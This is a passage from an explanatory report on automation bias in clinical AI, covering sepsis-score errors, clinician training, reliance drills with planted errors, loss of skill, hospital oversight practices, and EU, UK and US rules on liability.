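4. If no explanation fits, the doctor sends blood tests and calls a senior, and treatment for suspected sepsis does not wait for agreement about the score.

The rule addresses both silence and dismissal because it lets the nurse speak up and obliges the doctor to respond. It still depends on someone noticing the conflict. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that displays could also list what nobody has yet measured. In the night case, "breathing rate not entered" beside the low score would have given the doctor a reason to count the patient's breaths before the nurse had to speak.

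Too many triggers would make the pause another routine alert that staff ignore. Limiting the triggers to a few findings that are dangerous to ignore, such as new confusion, fast breathing or falling blood pressure, would miss some errors, but staff would have reason to take each pause seriously. A hospital could test the rule in simulation by giving staff both wrong and correct scores and counting how often a pause prevents harm and how often it delays needed care.

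## Training individuals and teams

A rule that staff should pause when a confused patient has a low sepsis score works only if the nurse recognises new confusion as a danger sign, remembers the rule at 2 a.m. and is used to speaking up. All three take practice, but hospitals use the word "training" for activities that teach different things, and a course that improves one of these abilities may not improve the others.

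### Four kinds of training

| Kind of training | Example | Premise it is meant to strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how AI works | A lecture on which patients a sepsis score tends to miss | The colleague has the information needed to see the error |
| Warnings about automation bias | A briefing on omission and commission errors | The colleague judges the case without leaning on the same output |
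| Practice with a system that fails | A simulator session in which the score is sometimes wrong | The colleague judges the case without leaning on the same output |
| Rehearsal of team roles | A nurse and a doctor practise a disagreement about a patient | The colleague speaks up, and the objection changes the patient's care in time |

Knowledge, warnings and practice can also help the clinician who sees the AI's recommendation first. If that clinician rejects a wrong recommendation, colleagues don't need to catch the error. Training cannot ensure that a second person sees the patient, because that depends on the rota.

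All four kinds also assume ordinary clinical skill. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with invented AI advice that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to follow wrong advice and to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Someone who cannot interpret the eardrum has little basis for judging advice about it, and a lecture on AI will not teach that skill. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, likewise found much less automation bias among those further along in their training (odds ratio 0.09).

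### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

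An experiment suggests that some training can make errors less common, even if it doesn't eliminate them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students had already learned to find faults by hand, and they could call up the raw readings at any time.

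The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students, who then received feedback on how many faults they had detected. For the other half, it worked perfectly. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth and last.

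| Behaviour in the test | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute when no alarm had sounded | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The training therefore sharply reduced omission errors, but only at the first miss. By the second, students who had only received a warning did almost as well as the trained students, presumably because they had now experienced a miss themselves. The training gave students that experience in practice, before the test. In a hospital, similar training would let clinicians encounter their first silent failure in a simulator instead of in a patient with sepsis. They cannot rely on learning from a real failure, because the doctor who accepted the false "low" result may have gone home before anyone discovers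 the infection.

Commission errors did not fall, and 74% of the students carried out the repair for the false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which students saw false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look up more readings when the aid gave no diagnosis.

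People seem to lose trust in the function that failed them, not in the whole machine. A doctor who has seen a sepsis score miss a patient may therefore look harder when no alert fires, but still accept a wrong dose from the same software. Hospitals would need to let staff practise with each kind of failure. Warnings may instead help staff reject wrong advice, since teaching Skitka's students about omission and commission errors reduced only their commission errors.

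More checking doesn't guarantee a better decision. One in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked up every reading needed to prove it wrong. The groups were small, and because the test took place on the same day as the training, the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last into clinical work months later. The results are evidence that training can help, but they are also compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that it cannot fully prevent automation bias.

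### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, described earlier, all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Planted errors still lowered the doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores by 14 percentage points. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also reports that their first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice, a gap of 18.3 points after adjustment.

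These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice the average. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It does not show whether the course helped, because it randomized who received flawed advice, not who received training. Trained doctors lost 14 points. If untrained doctors would have lost 25, the course prevented almost half of the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) accurately reports that AI training did not eliminate automation bias.

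To measure the value of a course, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or to wait, then give half of each group sound AI advice and the other half flawed AI advice. Comparing the two groups' responses to sound advice would show whether the course had merely made doctors suspicious of all of it.

No trial from 2026 appears to have randomised the training itself. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors, all of whom had training in AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

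*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial mentioned earlier, tested nudges that a hospital could add to a course. In the trial, 72 doctors who already had AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

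A course could teach doctors the general accuracy figure, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible remedy for automation bias. But the traffic light is meant to show which individual recommendations are likely to be wrong, and no course can teach that in advance. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. The light would also offer little protection against errors that all the models share.

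### Reliance drills

A hospital can test whether its staff catch AI errors only if it knows which recommendations are wrong, and in daily work nobody knows this at the time. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors. They compare these drills to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

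Their medical example is an AI assistant that drafts replies to patients' emails, which doctors can edit or send unchanged. The drill has five steps:

1. The organisers choose an error that is small but could affect a patient's health. They can write it themselves or instruct the language model to mislead the reader. Hunter and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, which then attributed a heart sound typical of a hole between the upper chambers to a narrowed valve.
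2. They assess the risk and decide whether to run the drill during real work or in a separate test environment.
3. They plant the error without warning, in perhaps one email in a thousand, and record whether the doctor reports it or tries to send it. The email system prevents the doctor from sending anything during the drill.
4. They make sure that nobody came to harm and discuss the drill with the doctor, partly so that the doctor doesn't start rejecting good advice.
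5. They act on failures, starting with a simple warning. Doctors who keep missing errors might take a course on methods such as checklists. If many doctors fail, the hospital may have to redesign the work or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

The feedback makes the test a form of training. Like the students who encountered missed faults, the doctor experiences a failure personally, but this one occurs in the doctor's own work and doesn't harm a patient.

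A doctor can miss a planted error without being overreliant. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would solve better alone, but the drill does not measure what the doctor would have done alone. In the Spanish experiment, doctors who had not seen the wrong suggestions often gave the same answers anyway. To reduce this problem, organisers could first give the same question to other doctors without the AI's draft, then use only errors that almost all of them avoid.

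Results for individual doctors will also be unreliable. A doctor who handles 40 emails a day on 220 days a year would see about nine planted errors. Someone who catches 80% of errors has an 87% chance of missing at least one of the nine, and someone who catches 95% has a 37% chance. A hospital can therefore learn little about a doctor from one miss. But 200 doctors would produce about 1,800 results a year, enough for a useful estimate of how often the hospital's doctors miss such errors.

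Hunter and colleagues propose a trial of drills with planted errors but give no results. At least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two planted errors followed by feedback. Comparing the two groups with AI would show whether the drills reduce overreliance and whether they make students reject too much good advice.

### Patient safety, consent and staff trust

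In a live drill, the risk to patients depends on whether the organisers can stop the error in time. They can block an email, and most patients' questions can wait a few minutes, but a false sepsis score could spread through the notes and the handover before anyone ended the drill. Hunter and colleagues advise against live drills where staff work under time pressure, decisions are irreversible or there are few other safeguards. For a sepsis score, a hospital could instead use past cases in a training copy of the electronic record, although staff would then know that no patient was waiting.

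Patients might also object to a hospital putting false medical advice into a draft reply to them without their agreement, even if the advice is never sent. The hospital could answer that it tests its safety systems in many ways without asking each patient, but that answer is much weaker if the drill delays care or puts the patient at risk. Using invented messages would avoid the problem, provided that doctors could not easily tell them from real ones. Staff also have a claim to be informed. A hospital can announce that it runs drills and explain who will see the results without revealing when the next one will be.

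Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that employees may become anxious if they think someone could trick them at any moment. Some might switch to online AI tools that the hospital does not monitor, which would make their mistakes harder to find. Sharing individual results only with the doctor concerned, and giving managers the totals, would probably reduce both problems. The experiments on shared monitoring suggest that individual feedback encourages careful checking, but a hospital can provide it without disciplining doctors for every error they miss.

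### Simulation for teams that include an AI system

An email drill tests one doctor, so it cannot show whether a nurse's doubt would have reached that doctor. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* calls for simulations in which the AI system has a defined role in the team's work. A session based on the night case might run as follows.

Before the exercise starts, the facilitator explains what the sepsis score is for, which measurements it uses and where it is known to fail. The nurse then finds that the patient is newly confused, while the doctor sees "low risk of sepsis" on the screen and gets a call about another patient. Each has only part of the information, so the nurse has to speak up and the doctor has to take the concern seriously. They could also practise getting more information from the software, for instance by asking whether the score used the patient's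 breathing rate. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that a team may never see useful information in an AI system if nobody knows to ask for it.

Afterwards, the facilitator asks each team member when they first had a doubt, whether they voiced it and what they expected to happen if they did. The team then treats another patient, whose low score is correct. Without cases in which the software is right, staff could pass every session by rejecting its recommendations.

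The simulated software should have the delays, wording and typical failures of the real system. If it always responds instantly and indicates when it is uncertain, staff will be unprepared for a product that does neither. Hospitals would also need new ways to assess the session, because the established rating scales for teamwork in anaesthesia, surgery and emergency care cover only how people work with each other, not whether a team was right to override the software. A hospital could record how long it took for someone to re-examine the patient, who prompted it, and how often the team gave unnecessary treatment.

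The simulations in London and Switzerland described earlier show that researchers can create such scenes with working clinicians. Those studies observed clinicians' actions but did not test whether clinicians improved with practice. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* calls for researchers to follow trainees from simulation into work with real AI systems, since good performance in a simulator may not carry over.

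Regular rehearsal also takes a lot of time. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) report that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. The same rule would take 1,280 staff hours a year for a ward with 80 doctors and nurses. Medicine has similar exercises, such as drills for a rare complication of eye surgery, but hospitals tend to hold them irregularly.

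### The colonoscopy study and the loss of skill

Clinicians who can no longer do a task themselves gain little from practice in questioning AI output. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues in Poland compared how well doctors found adenomas without AI before and after they began using it routinely. Ong and colleagues report that detection was 6.0 percentage points lower afterwards. If detection means finding at least one adenoma in a patient, doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients in every 100, and some of the patients they missed might later develop a cancer that the doctor could have prevented.

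A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the decline. The doctors' workload or the mix of patients may have changed over the same period, and there was no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI. The examinations that doctors still perform without AI may also be unusual, for example because they take place on busier days or in rooms without the equipment. A stronger study would introduce AI to departments in random order and test all the doctors without it at regular intervals.

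Later papers have interpreted the result differently. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* treats it as evidence about whether doctors retain their skills. Ong and colleagues more cautiously say it suggests "a potential dependency effect". A doctor may still recognise an adenoma but search the screen less actively, out of a habit of waiting for the software to mark it. A few sessions without AI might break that habit, whereas a doctor who has forgotten what flat adenomas look like needs teaching.

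Either kind of decline would weaken a second check. In the earlier invented example, an independent second check let 16% of wrong recommendations reach the patient. If long reliance on AI raised the share of wrong recommendations that each clinician accepts from 40% to 60%, the share reaching the patient would rise to 36%. A hospital cannot solve this by choosing a different colleague from the same department to do the check, because everyone there may have used the same software for just as long.

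### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Younger doctors who rely on AI may never develop the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. Ong and colleagues consider this "never-skilling", one of the risks that prompted the DEFT-AI method of supervision, the more fundamental concern for younger doctors. They cite growing evidence that people who learn with AI tools acquire shallower knowledge than those who direct their own learning.

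*Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes how AI systems often prioritise common findings and filter out unusual ones that were absent from their training data. Trainees who rely on the software may therefore get less practice with rare growths, which the software is also most likely to miss. In emergency medicine, trainees may stop thinking of possible diagnoses for themselves. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, experimental evidence shows that structured help from a language model can improve immediate diagnostic performance, but the convenience may also reduce independent thinking.

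A teacher who sees only a trainee's results with AI might therefore mistake the improvement for learning. The colonoscopy study's method would not reveal the problem either, because a trainee who never had the skill shows no decline. Training programmes would have to test trainees without AI and compare them with earlier trainees, or with others who began using AI later.

### Practice without AI and delayed access

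Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when the weather is good and the workload is low. Ong and colleagues, who include flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, suggest a similar minimum amount of practice without AI for clinicians. Hospitals could record how clinicians perform without AI to detect any decline. They rarely have such records for experienced doctors, although the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly tests the people who grade its images.

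Practising without AI may disadvantage the patients involved. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, a patient whose doctor switches it off for practice may leave with an undetected adenoma. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations with known results, which takes staff time but puts nobody at risk. Where there is time for a second look, they could also record their own judgement before switching the AI on for the same patient. Ong and colleagues also mention "surprise breaks" from AI, which would test whether a department can cope if the AI fails. Surprise breaks involving real patients raise some of the same objections as live reliance drills.

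Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. *From authoring to editing*, the proposal for trainees who review AI-drafted notes, takes a similar position on writing. It proposes that trainees learn to write notes themselves before they start correcting AI drafts, because composing a note makes them decide what matters and justify a plan. It adds that nobody has yet established when a trainee is ready to switch.

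Electronic health records show the risk of delaying trainees' access to a tool without teaching them about it. When US hospitals adopted these systems, medical schools largely restricted students' access and did not introduce formal training. The American Medical Association later called for such training after observing that poor preparation was affecting first-year residents. Trainees also have strong reasons to use AI early. *From authoring to editing* cites a study of AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from the recorded conversation between doctor and patient. Clinicians who used them saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, and residents saved 94 minutes. Residents who are denied such a large time saving may use AI without telling their supervisors. A delay is more likely to work if it has a clear end, such as a test of unaided skill, and if trainees learn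 to criticise AI output before they depend on it.

### Exercises for reviewing notes written by AI

Doctors who use an AI scribe edit drafts instead of writing them, and these drafts can be fluent and well organised even when they are wrong. *From authoring to editing* proposes exercises, most of them built around simulated consultations, to train four abilities.

| Ability | What the trainee does | What the teacher measures |
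|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Corrects a draft that contains planted mistakes and omissions | The share of each type of error that the trainee finds and corrects |
| Restoring the clinical reasoning | Corrects a draft whose facts are right but whose emphasis or order is misleading, and explains the changes | The quality of the explanation and agreement with a reference note |
| Writing without AI | Writes a complete note with the scribe switched off, at regular intervals | The quality of the notes over time |
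| Judging when to trust the draft | Decides whether to use, edit or reject drafts from both easy and difficult consultations | Agreement with experts, and whether the trainee's confidence matches their accuracy |

Omissions are the most common error in AI-generated notes, according to research cited in *From authoring to editing*. To find them, a trainee needs to have taken part in the consultation or have a recording of it.

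In the night case, a draft could be accurate and still mislead. It might open with "Fever, comfortable, sepsis score low" and mention the new confusion only in the last line, after the patient's sleep and appetite. A trainee who checks only the facts would approve it. The exercise on clinical reasoning would require them to move the confusion to the top and explain that it makes sepsis more likely despite the low score.

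In the exercise on trust, trainees review a draft and estimate how many of its errors they found before they see their results. A trainee who believes they found nine of ten errors, but found only five, learns about their own checking as well as the software's mistakes. This could persuade trainees more than a general warning about automation bias, although nobody has tested that yet.

Few medical schools appear ready to teach any of this. The paper reports a May 2026 search of the public materials of 25 well-funded US schools, which found that two had made AI part of the core medical curriculum and two were running pilots. None of the curricula found explicitly covered AI scribes. The paper also reports that no study has measured whether trainees notice the errors in the AI-written notes they sign. It suggests that simulation centres use drafts with known errors to compare trainees who have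 done the exercises with those who have not.

Schools would have to keep the exercises up to date. A trainee who has learned to expect mistakes when several people speak at once may make needless corrections to a better scribe's notes and overlook the new kinds of mistakes in them.

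## How hospitals organise checking in practice

Training prepares clinicians to question AI output, but managers decide how much time they have for it and what happens to the errors they find. Suppose the day doctor in the night case notices the patient's confusion at 8.30 a.m. and starts treatment for sepsis. The team has caught the software's mistake, but if the doctor has nobody to report it to, the software will keep rating similar patients as "low risk", and other teams will have to catch the same mistake without warning.

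### Checking takes up working time

AI tools often give an answer without the reasons for it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines how professionals deal with this opacity when they use AI for diagnosis. It draws on an in-depth field study of radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital, according to Lifshitz-Assaf's abstract of the same title. A radiologist whose reading differs from the software's can look at the image again, ask a colleague or pick one of the two answers. Looking again or asking a colleague takes time, so a department that expects radiologists to do either has to plan for fewer scans per hour.

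In some hospital jobs, checking is the main task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, the 2026 review of 140 studies, describes specialists who review the codes that software proposes for patients' records. They treat the codes as a "rough draft", correct them repeatedly and keep full responsibility for the result. Ward doctors and nurses, by contrast, usually have to fit checking around other work. According to the review, checking includes verifying outputs, dealing with false alarms, settling disagreements, writing down reasons and explaining the software to colleagues and patients. A study that measures only how fast clinicians reach a decision will miss most of this work.

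In *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), a press release from the market research firm Black Book Research, 59% of frequent AI users said they spent at least 30 minutes a day supervising or correcting AI output, and 82% said nobody tracked this time. The release also promotes a 90-day remedy for the problems it describes, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

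The legal scholar Price doubts that clinicians can oversee AI well when they are rushed, and he expects the problem to be worst in poorly funded settings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles. For example, a hospital could have doctors count a feverish patient's breaths and ask about new confusion before accepting a low sepsis score. This takes about a minute, and the hospital can teach it, allow time for it and audit it. An instruction to check every sepsis score is too broad because it does not tell doctors what to check or when to stop.

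Clinicians who use a tool every day can tell managers where it gets in the way. For Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, researchers interviewed clinicians about a sepsis system that was already in use. As the title indicates, the paper is concerned with adoption, which is a different goal from catching errors. A hospital where clinicians followed every alert without thinking would have achieved full adoption. (One of the listed affiliations is a company, Bayesian Health.)

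### What researchers have measured

The 2026 review covers 140 studies published from January 2015 to October 2025. Its counts show that researchers have seldom examined the behaviour a hospital would need to monitor.

| What the studies did | Number of the 140 |
|---|---|
| Reported a positive result on their own measure | 121 |
| Measured clinicians' trust in the AI | 57 |
| Measured trust by what clinicians did, such as overriding the AI | 17 |
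| Measured whether trust matched the AI's accuracy | 6 |
| Focused on putting AI into practice | 11 |
| Proposed continued monitoring after launch | 6 |

Most of the studies that measured trust did so by asking clinicians about it. But a doctor who claims to distrust AI may still accept a low score from it at 2 a.m., and the reviewers found too little evidence to estimate how far what clinicians say differs from what they do. The 121 positive results do not provide that evidence, because they include faster work and higher user satisfaction, which could both occur even if clinicians accepted more wrong recommendations.

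According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, better detection achieves little for patients if staffing, escalation and access to treatment stay the same. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four measured patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis.

A hospital cannot assume from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance that anyone has studied how patients fare when its doctors use an AI tool. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed trials whose records do not name the device. Some devices also do narrow jobs, such as measuring part of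 a scan, for which deaths would be an unsuitable test.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review in which researchers checked 12 studies for oversight after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. That goes further than the finding, since a paper about building a model may leave out what the hospital did afterwards. Duke and Kaiser Permanente, for example, gave nurses a continuing role in reviewing alerts. Still, a hospital looking for an arrangement to copy would find little in these 12 studies.

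There is also little advice on how to monitor clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, an earlier scoping review, includes 39 sources, of which a third are opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third are simulations. The reviewers found one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure. The most common measures, such as the share of sick patients that a model detects, cover only the software's performance, so they would not show whether clinicians accept its mistakes.

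### Testing and policies in US hospitals

About a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), and few of them piloted or monitored it comprehensively. More recent interviews suggest that testing before launch has become common. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes a report based on interviews with 27 leaders of US health systems in May and June 2026. The percentages imply that 25 of the organisations had bought AI from outside suppliers and 23 of those had evaluated it. Only 12 of the 27 leaders had a dedicated testing environment.

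The leaders also meant different things by "validation". Some checked that the tool worked smoothly in daily use, while others tracked its accuracy, bias and any decline over time. Most judged a tool's value more by efficiency and productivity than by results for patients. Under the loosest definition, a hospital could validate a sepsis score by confirming that it appears on the right screen, without checking how many cases of sepsis it misses.

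Hospitals also differ in who makes these decisions. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a study that identified three approaches. Some centres have thorough written procedures for reviewing AI. Others adapt the procedures they already use for electronic records and older decision support. In the rest, one person decides which models to use, with no consistent requirements for evaluation. A capable person may decide well and quickly, but if that person leaves, a doctor who reports a dangerous score may not get a reply.

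Clinicians often do not know of any rules on using generative AI. In March 2026 the research firm Ipsos polled 203 physicians and 152 nurses for Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells medical information. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 27% knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organisation. Of these, 35% knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy of its output, and 22% knew of a policy on the respective responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. Multiplying these percentages gives about 9% and 6% of all the clinicians polled. More hospitals may have such policies, but they will not change the behaviour of clinicians who do not know about them.

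### What the law requires of hospitals

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that the Act classes most clinical AI tools as high-risk, including software for diagnosis, triage and decision support. It calls a hospital that uses such a tool a "deployer" and gives it duties separate from the developer's. The hospital must follow the tool's instructions, monitor the tool in use and keep logs. It must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

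A course alone would arguably not meet that last requirement. In the night case, the junior doctor knew how to recognise sepsis and had the authority to disregard the score. But the hospital had provided no figures on how often the score was wrong, and the doctor had other patients waiting. Macrae's interviewees in English healthcare described the same lack of support.

If an affected patient asks, the hospital must also explain the AI's part in the decision. Nobody could have done this from the notes in the night case, because the doctor copied "low risk of sepsis" without mentioning the score. Recording the source of a statement would therefore inform the next doctor and help the hospital comply with the law.

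Breaching the duties for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the deadline, and cited an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Hospitals could use the delay to find out whether their staff catch errors, but they may be tempted to concentrate on training certificates because inspectors can check those more easily.

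According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the UK government agreed on 6 October 2026 to take forward all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. The government promised stronger checks on products already in use, because AI tools may change with updates and perform differently from one hospital to another, which a single assessment before sale cannot cover.

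### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

Laws and policies that require a human decision also affect who gets the blame when the decision is wrong. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, discuss NHS England guidance under which a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. As a "liability sink", the clinician absorbs the legal consequences of a recommendation without any say in how the system produces it.

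One example from Lawton and colleagues is a system that recommends insulin to patients with diabetes. A clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its recommendation may make them doubt their own sound judgement. Lawton and colleagues compare this to Tesla collisions, in many of which the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react. A doctor usually has longer and can examine the patient, so the comparison is strongest for errors that the doctor could not detect at the bedside.

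Under English law, the clinician is the easiest party to sue. A hospital normally pays for its employees' negligence, but the patient must first show that an individual clinician was at fault. Suing the developer is harder and more expensive because the patient must identify a defect in software that nobody can fully explain. The product liability rules date from 1987 and appear not to cover software supplied without hardware. A clinician who loses a case can seek a contribution from the developer, but faces the same difficulties, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims. The patient could also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training, but this takes more evidence than suing the clinician.

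Lawton and colleagues fear that many clinicians will respond by switching the AI off, which would lose its correct recommendations along with its errors. They also describe the toll on clinicians involved in serious mistakes, some of whom develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning what went wrong often helps them recover, but that is difficult when nobody can explain the AI's error. Fear of blame may also stop people from reporting errors, and the hospital would then lose its best chance to warn others. (Lawton leads work on clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford and declares himself "a potential liability sink".)

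The main argument for leaving the final judgement with a clinician is that the software lacks relevant information about the patient. A diabetes system works from coded data and cannot easily take into account that a patient dreads injections. In the night case, the decisive fact was in a nurse's note. Thirteen of the papers reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* argue that the clinician remains responsible, some because AI is not yet reliable or explainable enough. Two papers in the review point out that developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision, even though the clinician is still responsible for it.

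*How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*, an opinion article in The Medical Republic, argues that Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, should exempt AI tools from some requirements if a clinician supervises them in a defined way. Australian doctors already use AI scribes widely. The article argues that a ban would be impractical and that an exemption would bring such tools under enforceable standards. But safety would then depend on clinicians noticing errors, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they would. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring evidence that supervisors catch a specified share of planted errors.

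Lawton and colleagues do not object to clinicians taking the final decision, but they want AI to give clinicians something more useful than a recommendation to accept or reject. The diabetes system could predict the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, so that the doctor and patient could choose together. Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians would more readily accept liability for a decision they understood and controlled.

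This is a reasonable proposal, but more information does not always improve judgement. Of the 53 studies in the 2026 review that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these helped clinicians understand the output or diagnose accurately. In 22 studies, the format mattered, and some formats overloaded clinicians or made them rely on the AI too much. A predicted 4% risk of heart attack can also be wrong, and discussing it for ten minutes may only make the patient and doctor more confident in it.

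### Dividing responsibility by control

In a November 2026 brief, the American Medical Association (AMA) proposes distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. A month earlier, the AMA had published a framework for agentic AI, which can carry out clinical tasks with some independence. The framework bases accountability on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Neither courts nor hospitals have to follow it, and the AMA represents doctors, who benefit when others share liability. But the framework's criteria are useful for analysing an error, and the table applies them to the night case.

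| Participant | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor | That this patient was confused and breathing fast | Read the nurse's note, counted the breaths and ordered tests |
| Hospital | How many of its patients with sepsis had low scores | Told staff how often the score missed sepsis, or stopped using it |
| Developer | How the model performed in testing and which data it ignored | Improved the model, or replaced "low risk" with a less reassuring phrase |

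The junior doctor still bears some responsibility, because the evidence against the score was available to them. But the junior could have helped only this patient, while the hospital and the developer could have prevented the same error in many others. They also had information that no doctor could have gathered on a night shift.

"Responsibility" can also mean legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance or regulatory oversight, which Agyei (2026) distinguishes in *Beyond the algorithm*. After the night case, a court might decide who pays compensation, while a professional body considers whether the doctor's conduct was acceptable. The hospital would have to decide what to do about the score, and a regulator might consider whether the product should stay on sale. The hospital could settle the patient's claim and leave the score running unchanged, because a settlement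 does not oblige anyone to fix the software. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for such gaps between having laws and having someone who carries out each task.

### Testing a tool silently before launch

A hospital that accepts its share of responsibility needs to know how often the tool is wrong and what staff do when it is. The hospital can run the tool without showing clinicians its output, track how often clinicians accept its recommendations, and collect error reports. Each method misses information that another can provide.

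| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | How often the tool is wrong about the hospital's own patients | How staff respond to its output |
| Acceptance rates | Changes over time and differences between wards | Whether the accepted recommendations were right |
| Error reports | Mistakes and practical problems that staff noticed | Mistakes that nobody noticed |

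In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients where the hospital intends to use it, but the clinical team does not see its output while treating them. The hospital later compares the output with what happened to the patients. University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that no formal guidelines exist for such trials. In a review by the university's researchers, some trials used measures that were not clinically useful, and others reported the bare minimum.

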